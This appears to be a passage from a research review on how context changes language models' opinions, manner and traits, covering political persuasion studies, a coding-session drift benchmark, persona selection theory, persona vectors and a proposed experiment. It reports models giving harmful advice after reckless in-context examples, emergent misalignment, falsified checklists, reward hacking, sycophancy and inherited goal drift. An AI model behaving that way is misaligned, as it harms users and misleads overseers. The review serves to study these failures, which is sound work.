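| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
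| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |

One-sided persuasion changed more of GPT-5's opinions than debate did, between 61% and 73% depending on the technique. For Claude, the rate was 15% to 29%. Some of these were changes in refusal rather than moral opinion, because each safety query was a request that one model would answer and the other would refuse.

The debate results are also weak evidence of a shift in disposition, because each debate was about the question the model then answered, and the researchers didn't ask about dilemmas that the debate hadn't touched.

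Reading is closer to ordinary work, but its effect is smaller than it appears in the table. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers after reading, but its share of conservative answers rose by only 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 after progressive ones, so most of the changes must have cancelled each other out. Some may also be due to chance, because the models wrote out a reason before each choice, and that reason can vary each time. The main results include no test of how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question twice with nothing in between.

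The amount of text mattered in some cases. During persuasion, the models' stated opinions changed mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Geng and colleagues also had four models read texts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer conservative texts generally changed more opinions. Progressive texts changed opinions early or not at all, perhaps because the models already gave mostly progressive answers and could move less in that direction.

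Web research changed models' opinions less than reading did. The researchers suggest this is because research agents often avoid copying whole documents for copyright reasons, so their contexts hold short excerpts and summaries instead of a complete book.

### Whether actions changed too

To measure the model's actions, the researchers gave it tasks in which each choice implied a stance. In one, the model worked at a border checkpoint and used software tools to approve or deny applicants, one of whom had no documents. When the model denied entry, the judge model recorded support for stricter immigration controls. But an agent with liberal views on immigration might also turn away someone without papers because the job requires it.

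The paper's results fit its main text, which describes a partial mismatch between changes in opinion and changes in action, better than its abstract, which says the two align. After debates, Claude changed 24.9% of its opinions and 40.0% of its actions. The persuasion technique affected opinions but had no detectable effect on actions. GPT-5 and Claude both changed their actions in 37% to 44% of cases, whichever technique the other model used.

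After research, Gemini changed 9.5% of its opinions but 23.6% of its actions. We can't attribute the 23.6% to research without knowing how often Gemini's actions change when it simply repeats the task. Even if the two rates were equal, opinions and actions might not have changed together, because a model could change its opinion on one subject and its action on another.

### Facts or general viewpoint

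Geng and colleagues tested whether specific facts or the general viewpoint of a text changed the models' opinions. For each survey topic, they replaced the 10 to 200 most relevant sentences in a text with a marker for removed content. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the original conservative texts and 83% to 90% after reading the masked versions. The researchers conclude that the broader framing causes the shift.

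The reverse test makes this less clear, because Grok again changed 90% of its answers when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences. Those sentences were evidently enough to produce the shift, but the rest of the text could also produce it without them. A long political book probably shows its viewpoint in so many places that removing 200 sentences doesn't hide it. The test is also small, with three conservative texts and ten topics, so each answer counts for 3.3 percentage points. DeepSeek changed only about five of its 30 answers even without masking, so masking could not reduce the number by much.

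### Work that a manager keeps rejecting

Political opinions can also shift a little when the context contains no political text. Imas, Hall and Nguyen, in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026), ran 3,680 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro played "Worker C" on a four-person team that summarised technical documents. In half the sessions, a manager soon accepted the work and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's politeness and whether workers who performed poorly risked replacement.

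Afterwards, the models rated political statements from 1 to 7. Repeated rejection made them question the legitimacy of the system slightly more, by roughly 2% to 5% of the scale. Their agreement that society needs radical restructuring increased the most. Of the three models, only Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution and unions. Pay and politeness made no large difference.

The models whose work was rejected also had longer conversations, so the study doesn't separate the effect of length from that of frustration. A better comparison group would get five or six rounds of clear, helpful feedback. Imas and colleagues accept that the models may be role-playing, and some of the models' writing raised the possibility of a test. Casting a model as an underpaid worker and then asking it about unions also gives it a fairly strong hint about the expected answer.

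In a smaller follow-up, the models wrote notes for future copies of themselves. They rarely mentioned politics but did describe their working conditions. New copies that read notes from the repetitive jobs expressed more critical views on average, even though their own work was easy. Imas and colleagues call this result preliminary.

### Manner in recorded coding sessions

*ContextEcho*, a benchmark from the consulting firm Accenture, measures how models talk about themselves after real work. Its first version used three recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The longest had 9,643 messages, and the other two concerned a manuscript and other documents. The researchers copied each recording at up to 12 points, asked a question in the copy and then discarded the copy, so the questions never affected the session itself.

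The 25 questions covered identity, experiences, preferences, the relationship with the user and the model's view of itself as a programmer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each answer from 0 to 3. An answer such as "I don't have preferences" scored high, and one that named Python as a favourite language without any qualification scored 0. The researchers asked the same questions after neutral filler text of the same length, arranged in similar turns. They define the drift as:

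drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the work session

A positive gap means the model sounded less like the default assistant after the work session than after the filler. On the five questions about programming, the gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of 23 models from 10 organisations. It ranged from −0.15 in Cohere's Command R7B to 1.00 in Kimi K2.6, although the researchers tested Kimi at only one point. Neither the developer nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted the size of the gap.

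Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.1 both had gaps near zero, but for different reasons. Llama scored about 2.6 after both kinds of text, so it kept sounding like an assistant. Claude scored about 0.9 after both, so it was already claiming preferences after the filler and had little room to drift further.

Newer models vary just as much. In tests from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 in Claude Opus 5, 0.16 in Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 in GPT-6.

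### How soon the change appears

The researchers measured the start of the longest session more closely in four Claude models. The table shows the drift gap after different numbers of messages.

| Messages | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.24 |
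| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.12 |

Most of these estimates are uncertain by about ±0.4, so small differences between rows mean little. Sonnet 4.5 changed after a single message, so accumulated work can't explain the change. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 changed within 25 messages, and Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift.

A revised version of the study extended the test to 57 sessions from 29 people and found no sign that drift builds up. In Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was already at its full size at the first measurements and then shrank very slightly. Shuffling a session, or replacing it with an unrelated real one, made almost no difference. The model seems to respond to the kind of text in its context rather than to a particular history. "Drift" is therefore a somewhat misleading name for what looks more like a quick change of manner that lasts as long as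 the work does.

One reason the gap didn't grow may be that most tests gave the model an extract of about 30,000 characters instead of the whole session. In tests with uncut sessions, the gap changed by only 0.01 from beginning to end, but the uncertainty was large (−0.17 to 0.18).

The average size of the effect also depends on the judge. For Sonnet 5, the main judge found a gap of about 0.17 across the 57 sessions. Four other judges gave lower figures, one of them −0.12, and the consensus of all five was 0.04, which suggests that Sonnet 5 barely changed. The larger differences between models are more reliable, because the models' order was the same under every judge.

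### Why summaries did not reset the drift

If old messages cause the drift, it should shrink after compaction, when Claude Code replaces those messages with a summary. In the first version of *ContextEcho*, the drift grew about as often as it shrank, over 20 comparisons in four models. In 169 later comparisons, it shrank by an average of 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The results with shuffled and unrelated sessions suggest that any coding session produces the same manner. A summary of coding work may therefore produce it too, because the summary keeps the subject and style of the work even though it drops most of the words.

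The timing of the test may also explain the result. In the longest session, the researchers took the later measurement 100 messages after each compaction. At the start of that session, three of the four Claude models had changed within 25 messages, so even if compaction reset them completely, they had time to drift again. A measurement on the first message after the summary would show whether compaction had reset them.

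### Why a short anchor worked

An inserted exchange of about 80 tokens, which the researchers call an anchor, was much more effective. It combines a reminder that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences with an example in which the user asks for a command to list files and the assistant replies only with "ls". After the anchor, nearly every model scored close to 3 on the programming questions.

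This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the reminder practically gives the model the answer that the judge rewards. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will deny having a favourite language. The reminder also raised the scores of models that hadn't drifted, so it works as a general instruction and doesn't specifically undo the effect of the session.

The researchers tested this with substitutes that had the same structure but unrelated content, such as unit conversions. In ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the average scores were:

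| Text inserted | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Short note headings | 1.90 |
| Unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions, given twice without the example | 2.99 |

Any short, orderly exchange restored some of the assistant's manner, between a quarter and nearly half as much as the anchor did. The rest of the effect came from the anchor's content. Repeating its instructions at the start and just before the question worked equally well, but a reminder of the session's original goal soon lost its effect.

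The anchor's effect lasted. Sonnet 4.5 still had the top score after 20 more exchanges, and in Sonnet 5 the anchor outperformed the substitutes for about 100 messages. For the Claude models, it also worked better as a recent user message than as part of the system prompt. Sonnet 4.5, for instance, scored 3.00 with the anchor in a user message and 2.57 with it in the system prompt.

### Values or only manner

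Answers changed more on some topics than on others. Averaged over six models that drifted, the gap was 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user, 0.61 for programming, 0.42 for preferences and 0.40 for experiences. The models talked more freely about tastes and feelings, but their answers to identity questions such as "What is your name?" changed little, with a gap of only 0.09.

On questions with fixed answers, such as 7 times 8, 21 of 22 models showed no gap. This helps rule out a general breakdown, but the judge was scoring manner, which can vary little in an answer like "56".

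None of the questions tests honesty, harmfulness or willingness to cheat, so the study gives no evidence that the models' values changed. The researchers say they measure the style of the output, not an underlying persona, and that nobody should use the scores to rank models by safety. Some of the "drifted" answers were reasonable. In one, Sonnet 4.5 chose Python because of the project it was working on, and a user might find that answer more useful than a disclaimer.

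The researchers also tried to change the manner by steering Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, and again found no support for a deeper shift. The activations moved as intended, but the judge's score fell slightly instead of recovering. The researchers tried only one layer and a few steering strengths, so another setting might have worked.

The change of manner could still break a program that runs a model's reply directly as a command, because a friendly sentence at the top could make the command fail. When a user asked for a single command with no explanation, four Claude models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after a work session than after filler, and their replies were typically 1.5 to 10 times longer. Models from other developers didn't have this problem, and Sonnet 4.6 had no trouble with stricter requests, such as one for an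 exact piece of JSON (a data format).

Long work sessions may also help. In 25 tests of the next step in a coding session, three models supplied more accurate details to their tools after a Claude session than after a GPT session of the same length. But the two sessions concerned different tasks, so the advantage may come from relevant information rather than manner. It also shrank when the researchers counted unusable replies as failures, and was then statistically significant only for Kimi K2.6. On four new tasks, old context at first seemed to make Sonnet 4.6 much slower, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the test.

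### What each study controlled for

Comparing a long session with three controls would help separate the possible causes. A fresh context would show the total effect of the added text. Irrelevant text of the same length would show how much of that effect doesn't depend on what the text says. The same session with the model's own turns removed would show whether the model is continuing its earlier behaviour.

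| Study | Fresh context | Irrelevant text of the same length | Same content without the model's own turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Yes | Not in the main results | No |
| *ContextEcho* | Yes, in the revised version | Yes | No |
| Imas and colleagues | No, the comparison was easier work | No | No |

In *ContextEcho*, Sonnet 5's score was 0.68 lower after work sessions than in a fresh context, but only 0.17 lower than after filler text, the control for length. If the two figures cover comparable sessions, about three quarters of the apparent drift also occurs with text unrelated to the work. Similarly, unrelated chat made some models more agreeable in the sycophancy experiments. The opinion shifts that Geng and colleagues reported might also shrink when compared with a length control, although length alone can't explain why opinions tended to move towards the politics of the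 text.

None of the three studies removed the model's own turns. In *ContextEcho*, most models read a transcript that Claude had written, presented as their own earlier work. Sonnet 4.5 had produced the longest session, but its gap of 0.63 was smaller than those of Sonnet 4.6 (0.72) and Haiku 4.5 (0.83). A model can evidently pick up the manner of earlier turns it didn't write.

Research on agents' goals points the same way. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managed a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when their context contained the history of a weaker agent that had already done so. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier evaluation of goal drift over more than 100,000 tokens, links the drift to agents' increasing tendency to match patterns as the context grows. Both results suggest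 that the assistant's earlier turns affect its later behaviour, even when another model wrote them. A researcher could measure this effect by giving a model the same code, tool results and user messages twice, once with the assistant's full replies and once with only its actions.

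## Whether one mechanism explains all the cases

In the long coding sessions, the assistant's earlier turns seemed to influence its later manner even when another model had written them. The model may have copied those turns, or it may have treated them as evidence about what kind of assistant was speaking. Most of the other cases are similarly ambiguous. There are at least five possible explanations, and several could apply to the same context. Each makes testable predictions.

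### Five explanations and how each could fail

If persona inference explains the shifts, the context changes the model's estimate of which character is speaking, and the model writes what that character would write. Traits absent from the context should therefore also change if the character has them. Text that isn't associated with a familiar character should have little effect.

A simpler explanation is continuation, in which the model extends the conduct in its context, whether the model produced that conduct or it was supplied, without inferring what kind of character would behave that way. If this is the mechanism, the change should stay within the kind of conduct shown, so a list of callous answers should lead to more callous answers but not to lies about unfinished work. A shift that begins when the context contains no such conduct also counts against continuation.

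Another possibility is belief by source, in which the model treats statements in its context as evidence about the question and gives more weight to sources that seem reliable. If so, the same claim should have more effect when it comes from a textbook than from a stranger, and a context that makes no claim about the question should have no effect.

If models learn from feedback, they shift towards whatever earned a better score or a warmer reaction. Reversing the scores while keeping the attempts the same should reverse the shift, and a context without feedback should produce no shift.

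Finally, the model may respond to the text as a request to play a role. If so, its internal estimate of what is true should hardly change, and the shift should shrink sharply when the context makes clear that nobody wants role-play.

### The argument from spillover

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out for Anthropic, is the most developed version of persona inference. It adds the prediction that training a model to respond to input x with output y will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. The essay is mainly about training, but it treats text in the context as another way of selecting a persona. Lu and colleagues similarly conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to the assistant's region of persona space.

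The strongest argument for this view is that training on one behavior can change others. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on insecure code can express a desire to harm people, although the code never mentions harming anyone. According to the persona selection model, this training makes a malicious character more probable, along with that character's other traits, because a person who slips security holes into someone's program is more likely to be malicious. If the model had learned only to write bad code, we would not expect its answers about people to change.

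Training on insecure code does not make the model broadly misaligned when the training prompts explicitly request that code. The persona selection model predicts this, because writing bad code on request is evidence of obedience rather than malice. Marks and colleagues also cite internal evidence from research on GPT-4o, which found a feature in the activations that became more active after this kind of training. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and steering with it strengthened or suppressed the misaligned behaviour.

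*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similar spillover occurs through context alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro was given eight examples of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then asked 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. In one condition the advice appeared as an assistant's answers to users, and in another the same words appeared as excerpts from documents. A second model scored the replies, and people checked a sample without knowing which condition each reply came from.

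The advice led to harmful replies more often when it was presented as an assistant's answers than when it was presented as documents, by 30 percentage points for the financial examples and 32 points for the sports examples. The documents had almost no effect. The gap remained on the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. On these questions, 28.6% of replies were harmful after the financial advice was presented as an assistant's answers, compared with 1.1% after the documents. In one case, the model advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family back home.

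Persona inference predicts both results, because an assistant's own answers are evidence about the assistant, while a document is mostly evidence about its author. Describing a misaligned persona without giving any examples also produced at least as many harmful replies as the examples did. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that biographical facts make a model misaligned only when they describe a harmful figure.

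### The case against the persona selection model

Other results from Liu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with persona inference. If a model infers its character from the assistant's earlier conduct, eight reckless answers in genuine earlier turns should change its behavior, but they had little effect. The rate of harmful replies stayed between 0% and 5% in Gemini and Grok 4.1 unless the final message asked the model to continue the earlier style and attitude. With that request, the rate rose to about 50% in Gemini. In Grok, it rose to 35% after the financial examples and 19% after the sports examples.

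The examples that worked without such a request were laid out as repeated blocks labelled as prompts and responses, with an empty response slot at the end. That format may itself have acted as a request. When the researchers told the model that similar pairs were negative examples, the harmful replies disappeared. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following could explain much of this, because a model that follows a harmful pattern will produce harmful replies. But instruction-following doesn't explain how the model interprets the pattern. To apply financial recklessness to a question about loneliness, the model had to pick up something more general than bad financial advice.

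The effect was also limited to certain models. It was weak in Kimi K2.5, and a small test found none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. The spillover argument therefore may not hold for every current model. Persona inference could still be correct, since post-training could make some assistant personas much harder to replace.

The research note *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* offers a more direct challenge. It tested whether a model reproduces mistakes it predicts its own character would make. The researchers wrote documents stating that Qwen3 holds a particular belief, such as one about the chemistry of an enzyme, and that the belief is false. They put up to 30,000 tokens of these documents in the context. The model then agreed that Qwen3 held the belief, but it still answered the chemistry questions correctly. The result was the same whether the system prompt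 identified the model as Qwen or as Claude.

After fine-tuning on about 20,000 such documents, the model gave the false answer more often when the prompt identified it as Qwen, but this effect was much smaller when the error could hurt a user. The researchers call this a negative result overall and think the model is mostly better described as being Qwen3 than as predicting what Qwen3 would say.

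The context part of this test has two weaknesses. All the documents came in a user's message, and Liu and colleagues found that documents rarely change a model's behavior. The documents also told the model which belief was wrong. A conscientious assistant that had just read about its own error would stop making it, so a model predicting what such an assistant would say might also answer correctly.

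A different problem is that reinforcement learning, according to *How does reinforcement learning affect models*, pushes a model towards whatever earns reward, whether or not any human-like character would behave that way. The main evidence is that a model's written reasoning can become less readable and less faithful under strong pressure, which we wouldn't expect if training only chose between existing characters. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could make their account less useful, although they didn't notice this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. A learned habit of finding whatever raises the score may explain reward hacking better than a dishonest persona does.

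Some evidence also suggests that post-training changes more than the assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would choose between a task that Claude likes and one that it dislikes, and had the model predict the user's next word. It gave 88% probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The pre-trained version usually gave the two sides nearly equal probabilities. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's preferences may have carried over to other characters. Alternatively, the network may have acquired preferences that belong to no character.

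The persona selection model's most serious weakness is that it is hard to refute. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised. Few human characters would do this. Marks and colleagues think the network tried to portray a coherent assistant and failed. That may well be right, but if lifelike behaviour supports the theory and bizarre behaviour counts as a failed portrayal, few results could contradict it. The essay also lists the exact meaning of "persona" as an open question. A usable test has to specify the character and its other traits before anyone sees the results.

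### Directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to measure traits inside a network. A persona vector is a direction in the network's activations that represents one trait. The paper focuses on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

An automated system takes a short description of a trait and writes prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite. The trait's vector is the difference between the model's average activations during the two kinds of reply. Steering the model with these vectors confirmed that they affect behaviour. The evil vector led it to describe unethical acts, the sycophancy vector led it to flatter the user, and the hallucination vector led it to invent information.

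The researchers also monitored the model by projecting its current activations onto the vectors to get a score for each trait. They tested this on various questions, with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The score was higher on prompts that led to replies showing the trait, and it rose before the model had written any of the reply, so a warning is possible before the behaviour appears. But much of this relationship could come from the difference between system prompts that encourage evil and those that discourage it. A harder test would keep the system prompt fixed and check whether the score predicts which replies show the trait.

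Marks and colleagues report that examples in the context also raise or lower the score, so the same vectors respond to prompts, examples and training. How the score rises with the number of examples could indicate what a vector tracks. If it tracked the log-odds in the belief-dynamics formula, with α = 0.5, the change in the score should be twice as large with 64 examples as with 16. If it tracked the probability of the trait, the score should level off once the model showed the trait nearly every time. Finding only that the score rises with more examples would fit either account, and would also fit a model that was only detecting more text about evil.

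Changes in a trait after fine-tuning also correlated strongly with shifts along that trait's vector. Before any training, Anthropic used the vectors to choose samples from a large collection of real conversations. Training on the samples that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector produced the most sycophancy. Some of these samples looked harmless to people and to a judge model.

The same method finds all three directions, but this doesn't show that the traits have one cause. The method subtracts one average from another, so it will produce a direction for almost any contrast. The researchers also applied it to politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

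Separate directions also do not prove that the traits have separate causes. When the researchers trained models on wrong answers to mathematics problems, evil, sycophancy and hallucination all increased. A single change, such as a move towards a careless or malicious character, could have affected all three directions, or the wrong answers could have damaged several systems independently. The vectors do show that a model can be steered towards one trait at a time, so "less like the assistant" is too crude a description of what changes.

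### How the explanations fare in each case

In the table below, "supported" means a result matched a prediction that could have failed. "Contradicted" means the explanation can't account for the case by itself, though it may still contribute. "Untested" includes cases where the available results fit several explanations equally well.

| Case | Persona inference | Continuation | Belief by source | Feedback | Role request |
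|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-trait answers as examples | Untested | Untested | Contradicted | Contradicted | Untested |
| Harmless biographical facts | Supported | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Supported |
| Reckless advice as examples | Supported | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Supported |
| A false claim in the question | Untested | Contradicted | Supported | Contradicted | Contradicted |
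| More agreement after long chats | Untested | Untested | Contradicted | Untested | Untested |
| A falsified checklist after low scores | Untested | Contradicted | Untested | Supported | Untested |
| Repeated use of an answer file | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Wrong labels as examples | Untested | Supported | Untested | Contradicted | Untested |
| Emotional and philosophical conversations | Supported | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
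| Opinions after reading | Untested | Contradicted | Untested | Contradicted | Untested |
| Manner after coding sessions | Untested | Untested | Contradicted | Untested | Untested |

More than half the cells are untested. For example, the dark-trait experiments fit persona inference well, but the test questions came from the same questionnaires as the examples, so nobody knows whether other traits changed. Repeated use of an answer file tests none of the five explanations, because a model that has found a useful file has an obvious reason to open it again.

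Four of the explanations each leave at least one case unexplained. Continuation can't explain why a model began falsifying checklists when its context held only honest ones. Belief by source can't explain why chat about unrelated subjects made some models more agreeable, and feedback can't explain shifts caused by lists without scores. Role request fits poorly with the effect of false claims, which changed models' answers about as much when only a private grader would see the answers and only correctness counted.

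Persona inference is the only explanation that no case in the table contradicts, but it is untested in eight of the eleven cases, and the table omits contexts that produced no shift. The strength of the evidence also varies among the cases that support it. For emotional and philosophical conversations, the support comes from a few examples in which holding a model near the assistant persona improved its replies. The latest message predicted much of the model's position relative to that persona, so the evidence for a lasting change of character is weak even in those conversations.

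The supported cells outside that column suggest a mixture of mechanisms. The effect of a claim on a model's answer depends on the claim's source, and removing a few copying heads closed over a third of the gap caused by wrong labels. Both results could still be attributed to persona inference, with a deferential character following claims and a careless one copying wrong labels. But that would explain the results only if it also predicted something new, such as a model becoming careless on other tasks after reading wrong labels.

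### Whether Bayesian inference unifies everything

A more ambitious proposal is that all these cases are Bayesian inference about something hidden, and that a persona is only one example. Bigelow and colleagues write the general idea as an average over hidden concepts, c, which for a list of separate concepts becomes:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) × p(c | x)

Here x is the context and y is the reply. The context changes how probable each concept is, and each concept makes some replies more likely than others. A concept could be a character, a labelling rule, a fact about the world or a guess about what the user wants. All five explanations can be written in this form.

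That flexibility is the main objection, because someone can choose a concept to fit any result after seeing it. The formula can reproduce every possible language model. Each complete text, meaning a context plus a reply, can count as its own concept, with a prior equal to the probability the model gives that text. Reading the context then rules out the texts that begin differently, and the formula returns exactly the model's own probabilities. The formula therefore makes no prediction until someone limits the concepts and fixes their priors.

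In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, Gemini gave harmful replies to about 40% of the questions when given up to eight examples of reckless financial advice. The rate fell to 27% with 16 examples and 8% with 64, and the model refused more often in longer contexts. The belief-dynamics formula can't produce this fall, because it counts every added example as more evidence for the trait. A Bayesian could explain the fall by adding a third concept, in which a long list of reckless advice is a sign that someone is attacking the model. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the result was known. The experiment also used only one set of examples, so the particular examples added at higher numbers may have caused the fall.

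Defenders of the Bayesian account can point to the belief-dynamics fit, which correctly predicted transition points at steering strengths that the researchers had left out. Those predictions would have been wrong if examples and steering had interacted irregularly, so they are good evidence that the two effects add up on the log-odds scale. They are weaker evidence for the hidden concept, since the formula also fitted a task in which the model only had to swap three labels.

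The theory also predicts that facts pointing to a familiar character should work better than facts that don't, and the failed personas could have refuted this. Lists of cities, dishes and bird names produced essentially no persona. But Berczi and colleagues offered their explanation, that these lists match no well-known character, after seeing the failures. A stronger test would first rank characters by how well known they are, then check whether the better-known ones need fewer facts.

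So only the narrow versions of the Bayesian account do more than redescribe results. Each fixes one or two concepts and predicts a number or a ranking. None yet uses the same concepts to cover the cases of a stubborn user, a low score and a long coding session.

### The same computation in different machinery

Even if one formula fit all the shifts, that wouldn't prove that one part of the network produces them. Two programs can both add numbers without sharing any code. Similarly, a model could process evidence about character with one set of weights and evidence about facts with another, and a researcher who saw only the answers would find the same curves as if one set handled both.

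Addition on the log-odds scale is particularly weak evidence for shared machinery, because the last step of a language model makes it easy to produce. To choose between "Yes" and "No", the model compares its final activations, h, with a list of output weights, u, for each word. Ignoring some rescaling, the result is:

log-odds of "Yes" over "No" = h · (u for "Yes" − u for "No")

If one mechanism adds 2 to this quantity and an unrelated mechanism adds 3, the total rises by 5, so the result from Bigelow and colleagues doesn't show that examples and steering act on the same internal belief. The result is still informative, because changes made in earlier layers pass through non-linear steps and needn't simply add.

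Pruning the weights behind sycophancy also weakened useful corrections but not, at least in Llama, the learning of arbitrary labels, so these behaviors share only some of their machinery. Nobody has tested how this pruning affects a dark trait or a biographical persona.

Changes of persona can also look similar in a model's outputs but differ in its internal representations. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far models internally represented false statements as true, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures raised the score for the figures' mistaken beliefs by only 0.05. Training that produced emergent misalignment raised the score for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The misaligned models were also much more likely to maintain false statements when challenged. The two tests used different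 statements, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but such a large difference makes it doubtful that adopting a persona always involves the same internal change.

### An experiment that would decide more

The existing studies use different models, traits and measures, so their results can't be combined into one answer. A better experiment would use one open-weight model to test several traits, such as callousness, sycophancy, reward hacking and lying, along with a harmless one like pedantry. For each trait, the context would contain 0, 8, 32 or 128 examples of similar length in the same format. Neutral examples would control for context length.

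After each context, researchers would measure all five traits, not only the one in the examples. The tests would use ordinary tasks in a new format, so copying the earlier answers wouldn't help. Suppose 32 callous examples raised the log-odds of callous advice by 3 and of lying by 1.2, compared with neutral examples. The increase in lying would be spillover. Pure continuation predicts no spillover, whereas persona inference predicts it when the likely character has both traits.

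The researchers would have to predict how examples of one trait affect the others before running the test, so that no one could invent a character to fit the results afterwards. They could give the pre-trained version of the model short stories about people with one trait and measure how likely it is to give those people each of the other four. If callous characters often lie in the model's continuations but pedantic ones don't, callous examples should increase lying more than pedantic examples do.

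Measuring the effect on the displayed trait matters as much as measuring the spillover to other traits. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives the example of a persona that is supposed to like risk. If the persona doesn't change which colour of phone case the model prefers, the description may have had a selective effect, or the model may have ignored it. Only a separate test of risk-taking can distinguish the two. Similarly, finding that callous examples don't increase lying is informative only if the examples do make the model more callous.

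Two variations would separate the explanations further. The first would present the same examples as documents about somebody else, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The second would state in the prompt that the user wants the assistant's usual conduct and no role-play. A shift that persisted despite this instruction would be hard to explain as a response to a role request. Other contexts could test the effect of feedback by including only scores that reward a trait, or test the effect of belief based on a source by including only a reliable source's statement that the assistant has the trait.

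The last step would carry interventions from one trait to another. The researchers would find the weights or the direction that supports the shift towards callousness, suppress it, and repeat the tests for every trait. They would then do the same starting from each of the others. A simple measure of how much traits i and j share is:

transfer = (fall in trait j's shift after suppressing i) / (fall in trait j's shift after suppressing j)

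A value near 1 would mean that the machinery found with one trait matters just as much for the other, and a value near 0 would mean that it hardly matters. The combination with spillover would be the most informative result:

| | Suppression carries over to other traits | Suppression affects only its own trait |
|---|---|---|
| Examples change other traits as forecast | One mechanism for inferring a persona | A similar inference in separate machinery |
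| Examples change only the displayed trait | Shared machinery for following examples | Separate mechanisms |

Suppression could carry over for a trivial reason, such as making the model ignore its context. The researchers would therefore also check whether the model could still learn arbitrary labels, follow instructions and accept good corrections. They would need a model that examples can shift. Llama 3.3 70B might work, since it adopts personas readily, but the 7-billion to 72-billion-parameter open-weight Qwen and Mistral models that Liu and colleagues tested mostly refused or became incoherent. A clear result in a susceptible model might not apply to one like Claude Opus 4.8, on which the same kind of examples had no visible effect.
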